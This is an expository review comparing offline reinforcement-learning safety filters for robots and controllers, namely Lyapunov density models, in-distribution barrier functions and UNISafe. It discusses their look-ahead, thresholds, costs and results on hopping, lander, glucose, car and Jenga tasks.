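In the integer example, a single wrong density estimate can change the planner's choice of path. Staying still at state 3 has a true density of 1/104. If the density model wrongly gives it 1/8, the state appears to offer a familiar action that the controller can repeat forever. The backup then lowers G from 4.64 to 2.08 for all three moves to the right, and the planner heads for the trap. The opposite error at state −3 would make the safe path look unsustainable, leaving the planner with no permitted move at the start.

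## Whether looking further ahead gives better results

A fair test of look-ahead would train two limits on the same recordings, with the same density estimate, and vary only the number of future steps each limit covers. Kang and colleagues came closest to this when they compared a planner limited by a Lyapunov density model with planners that had a single-step limit or no limit. The planner with the Lyapunov density model performed best on all three of their tasks, but the planners also differed in other ways that could have contributed to its lead.

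### Three tasks and four planners

Each task had a fixed dataset, which trained both the limits and the dynamics model.

| Task | Recorded transitions | Source of the recordings | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 8.5 million | Experts hopping forwards, hopping backwards or stopping, with added noise | Reach one of five positions |
| Lunar lander | 1.65 million | An expert landing at random places, with added noise | Land on one of two pads |
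| Blood glucose | 1 million | A standard feedback controller giving insulin | Keep glucose near 140 |

The right action for the two robots depends on the target, so copying the recorded actions would not be enough. At each time step, the planner chose from 1,024 random actions (8,000 for the lander).

One planner used a Lyapunov density model as its limit, another used the density from a normalising flow, and a third used the variance between the predictions of five dynamics models. The fourth had no limit. If none of the random actions met a planner's limit, a backup policy trained on that limit chose the action.

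The planner without a limit rarely succeeded. Planners with a limit on density or ensemble variance did better, and the Lyapunov density model did best on every task. Kang and colleagues report medians over five random seeds in bar charts, without a table of scores, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

### From falling over to standing still

All the limits depend on a threshold. To compare methods, Kang and colleagues describe each threshold by the percentage of recorded state-action pairs it would reject. At 50%, the density model and the Lyapunov density model reject the same number of recorded pairs, but the first rejects the rarest half and the second rejects the half with the worst prospects.

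The hopping robot results illustrate the trade-off. With the Lyapunov threshold at 0%, the robot fell over because the planner could still exploit errors in its dynamics model. At 50%, it hopped to the target. At 100%, it stood still, which kept it in familiar states but did not achieve the task. The 100% threshold rejects every recorded state-action pair, so the backup policy probably chose most of the actions.

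The failure rate alone would therefore favour a controller that does nothing. The average reward was low at both extremes and higher in between.

Kang and colleagues summarise each method's performance in two ways. The first is the reward at the method's best threshold, which a designer could find only by trying several thresholds in the real system or an accurate simulator. The second is the sum of the rewards over all the thresholds tested, which favours methods that work at many thresholds. The sum is useful for measuring how easy a method is to tune, but it depends on which thresholds the researchers include.

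### Other differences between the planners

The planner looked only one step ahead in all three tasks. For the hopping robot, it in effect chose whichever permitted action would bring the robot closest to its target on the next step, so any foresight about keeping the robot's balance had to come from the limit. This setup favours the Lyapunov density model, since planners usually look further ahead.

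A density limit on all the steps of a 10-step plan might have prevented some of the falls. The integer example does not rule this out, because its dataset changes with the horizon.

The Lyapunov density model also had information about failures, because Kang and colleagues labelled early endings as extremely rare when training it for the hopper and the lander. The paper does not say that the density baseline had this information. The baseline's limit was the flow's own output, and relabelling the recorded points afterwards would not change that output.

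Those failure labels might not have helped a single-step limit much, since they would forbid only the last step before a fall, when it may be too late to recover. But a model that carries the labels back to earlier steps is partly a conventional safety filter, so its success is not purely evidence for looking ahead with densities.

This difference matters more because of how Kang and colleagues measured success. They could not directly measure whether a trajectory stayed in-distribution, so they used the failure rate as a proxy, since most of their recorded points were far from failure. But a hopper can move in unfamiliar ways without falling, and some of the recordings end early. The relabelling and the failure rate are both based on the same events.

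The glucose task avoids the problem of relabelling, and the Lyapunov density model still did best there. But the task's two-dimensional state is much simpler than the hopper's, and the discount of 0.9 gives little weight to distant steps, so this result mainly supports looking a few steps ahead.

The comparison also leaves out methods that put a penalty into the value function, such as MOReL and MOPO, so it doesn't show which approach would work better for a designer who has only one task and doesn't need a reusable limit. The paper's appendix mentions a fourth task, controlling a ventilator, but reports no results for it.

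### Varying the discount

Changing the discount γ is one way to vary how far a limit looks ahead while keeping the same dataset and density estimate. At γ = 0, the Lyapunov density model would match the density model wherever the negative log-density is positive.

Kang and colleagues tried discounts of 1, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 on the lunar lander, with three seeds each, and compared them with the density limit. They plot the average reward and failure rate for each discount but draw no conclusion from the results in the text.

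Even clear differences would be hard to interpret. The lowest discount tested still gives 90% weight to the next step, so it is far from the single-step limit. A lower discount also reduces how much learning errors build up in the backup, according to the paper's error bound. It could therefore improve results by making the model easier to learn, even though the model looks less far ahead.

### Filters for navigation and driving

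Castañeda and colleagues tested in-distribution barrier functions as filters on a simple reference controller that ignores safety. In the navigation task, the controller steers a round robot straight towards a goal in a room with a square obstacle. In the driving task, it drives a car straight ahead at constant speed in a corridor with four right-angled turns.

They compared it with two single-step filters. One allows an action only if its density under a behavioural-cloning model is above a threshold, and the other only if an ensemble's predictions vary by less than a threshold. The table gives the percentage of time spent in collision, averaged over 20 runs. In the navigation task, this includes time when the robot's centre was outside the room. Intervention is the sum of squared differences between the filtered and original actions, so lower values mean the filter changed the actions less.

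| Filter | Navigation: collision | Navigation: intervention | Driving: collision | Driving: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Cloning density, low threshold | 35.6% | 86 | 21.9% | 714 |
| Cloning density, middle threshold | 13.9% | 146 | 14.4% | 727 |
| Cloning density, high threshold | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble, low threshold | 43.9% | 150 | 78.7% | 29 |
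| Ensemble, middle threshold | 43.8% | 95 | 78.6% | 43 |
| Ensemble, high threshold | 42.9% | 53 | 81.5% | 209 |

The barrier function had the lowest collision rate in both tasks. In navigation, the strictest density filter had a collision rate nearly as low but changed the actions much more. In driving, the barrier function intervened less than half as much as any density filter. This suggests that looking ahead can make a limit less restrictive, because a filter that detects dangerous situations can allow unusual but harmless actions.

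The density filter had an advantage because its cloning model used the system's true state instead of images. Its disadvantages were that it chose from only 200 random actions and let the original action through unchanged if none of them passed. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, every limited planner had a trained backup policy.

The rule for what happens when the filter rejects every action may explain much of the ensemble filter's poor performance. A lower ensemble threshold is stricter because it permits less variance. In driving, the strictest ensemble filter intervened least, as one would expect if it often rejected all 200 actions and then let the car continue towards the wall. A backup policy for such cases might have corrected the car's course.

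The density baseline also limits only the action, so the barrier's advantage could come partly from accounting for the state. Castañeda and colleagues did not compare their method with a Lyapunov density model.

### When the predicted future is unreliable

Looking ahead helps only if the predictions are good enough. Seo and colleagues examined this by comparing their uncertainty-aware filter, UNISafe, with LatentSafe, a latent safety filter without the uncertainty term. Both filters look ahead, so the comparison measures the benefit of accounting for uncertainty, not of looking ahead.

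The simplest test uses a simulated car that always moves at 1 metre per second and must avoid a circular obstacle. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so it has to start turning early. The true dynamics are known, so the researchers could calculate exactly which states are safe.

With 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided danger and 50 random ones, LatentSafe classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. Over about 10,000 safe starting positions, their fallback policies kept the car safe 98% and 97% of the time. But in 181 harder cases where the car started facing the obstacle, LatentSafe's policy kept it safe 63% of the time, compared with 82% for UNISafe's.

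UNISafe's advantage over LatentSafe disappeared with more varied data. The two filters were compared on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states. With no random trajectories, LatentSafe scored 50%, no better than guessing, and UNISafe scored 84%. With 500 random trajectories, both scored 97%. The uncertainty term therefore seems to compensate for missing data.

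Seo and colleagues also tried density estimates as the measure of uncertainty. In a version of the car task without recorded failures, a filter that used the joint density of the compressed image and the action had a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 94% for UNISafe's usual measure. But its policy kept the car safe in only 77% of runs, compared with 97% with the usual measure. The density filter wrongly accepted 12% of unsafe states, compared with 5%, and a policy that searches for high safety values can steer toward those states. Filters that look equally far ahead and have similar balanced accuracy can therefore give very different results.

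### Blocks and a Jenga tower

A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues filtered two policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other a diffusion policy trained on 200 safe demonstrations. They also changed the blocks' size, weight and friction to make the task harder. Runs listed in the table as neither successes nor failures ran out of time.

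| Policy and blocks | Success: no filter | Success: LatentSafe | Success: UNISafe | Failure: no filter | Failure: LatentSafe | Failure: UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, standard | 58% | 68% | 72% | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Diffusion, standard | 52% | 42% | 57% | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning, harder | 48% | 51% | 64% | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Diffusion, harder | 17% | 18% | 38% | 58% | 62% | 31% |

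UNISafe had the fewest failures and the most successes in all four settings. LatentSafe helped the reinforcement learning policy, but the diffusion policy failed more often with LatentSafe than without any filter. The world model learned from data collected by the reinforcement learning policy, so it may have predicted the effects of the diffusion policy's actions less accurately. Looking ahead with an inaccurate model can give worse results than not looking ahead.

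One version of the filter learned only from successful runs and treated every failure as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues liken this to Lyapunov density models and in-distribution barrier functions. With the reinforcement learning policy and standard blocks, this version reduced failures from 41% to 28%, while UNISafe reduced them to 20%. They conclude that data from successes alone are not enough for complex tasks. However, this version was trained on only 1,500 trajectories and UNISafe on 3,000, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

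The UNISafe experiments also included a policy trained offline with a penalty on model uncertainty, much as in MOPO. On the standard blocks, this policy failed in 63% of runs, and adding the UNISafe filter reduced this to 26%. On the harder blocks, the filter reduced failures from 95% to 36%. This is some evidence that a penalty during training does not replace a limit at run time, but the experiment used only one penalty strength. The filter also learned from explicit failure labels, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of looking ahead.

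Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had made a Jenga tower collapse on a real robot setup. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the LatentSafe filter but in only 8% with the UNISafe filter. LatentSafe used a larger safety margin (0.2, versus 0.05 for UNISafe), which should have made it more cautious, so the difference in margins does not explain why it did worse.

The test used a single arrangement of blocks and replayed only failed attempts. It is good evidence that UNISafe can prevent these collapses, but it does not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a successful attempt.

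### Cost, tuning and over-caution

Most of the extra computation for a Lyapunov density model happens during training. For the hopping robot, Kang and colleagues trained the flow for 150,000 steps and then the Lyapunov density model for 3 million. They trained the Lyapunov density model for 500,000 steps for the lander and 200,000 for the glucose task. After training, the model adds little computation because the planner only has to evaluate one small network for each candidate action.

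The other two methods need to process images while the robot runs. The barrier filter takes less than 5 milliseconds per decision, well within the 20- and 50-millisecond time steps in its tests. UNISafe takes up to 100 milliseconds to process an image and calculate the uncertainty on a standard desktop computer, and its ensemble needs 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. The Jenga cameras produced a new image about every 67 milliseconds, so a filter that took the full 100 milliseconds could not check every image.

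Methods that look ahead are harder to tune. A density limit needs a trained density model and a threshold. The Lyapunov density model also needed a conservative term ten times as strong for the hopper as for the other tasks, and a different discount for glucose. UNISafe sets its uncertainty threshold automatically from held-out data, but the result is sensitive to that threshold. In the car task without recorded failures, raising the threshold by 0.3 made the filter accept 56% of unsafe states instead of 5%. Lowering it by 0.3 made the filter reject 15% of safe states instead of 7%.

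Preventing failures can also keep the robot from finishing its task. With the diffusion policy and standard blocks, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15%, but the share of runs that timed out rose from 4% to 28%. Successes rose only from 52% to 57%, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished attempts. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a dropped block is and whether the robot can simply try again.

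How the filter measures uncertainty also affects this balance. With the reinforcement learning policy and standard blocks, a version that did not separate randomness from lack of knowledge had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe (18% compared with 20%). But it overrode about half the actions, and 28% of its runs timed out, compared with 8% for UNISafe. Only 54% succeeded, fewer than with no filter.

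UNISafe can also halt the robot when even its fallback action looks too uncertain. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working after the researchers changed the colour of the target block but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting suits a table-top robot better than a moving car or a system that gives a patient insulin.

### Replications and missing comparisons

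Independent replications of the Lyapunov density model experiments appear to be scarce, although a short search may have missed some. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) applies the model to a new problem, adapting an offline policy at test time, and does not repeat the original comparison. It filters imagined trajectories using both the Lyapunov condition and an occupancy measure.

In other recent experiments, Seo and colleagues changed how their filter measures uncertainty but kept its look-ahead the same, and Tumay and colleagues changed the density estimator in a penalty on imagined steps. Neither study shows the effect of changing only the horizon while the dataset and density estimate stay fixed.

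The Lyapunov backup makes that experiment simple to run, because each undiscounted backup extends the density limit one step further ahead. Researchers could stop after 0, 1, 5, 20 and 100 backups and test each version with the same planner, backup policy and failure labels. Comparing these versions with a density limit applied to plans of the same lengths would show how much of the benefit requires a Lyapunov density model and how much a longer plan can provide.
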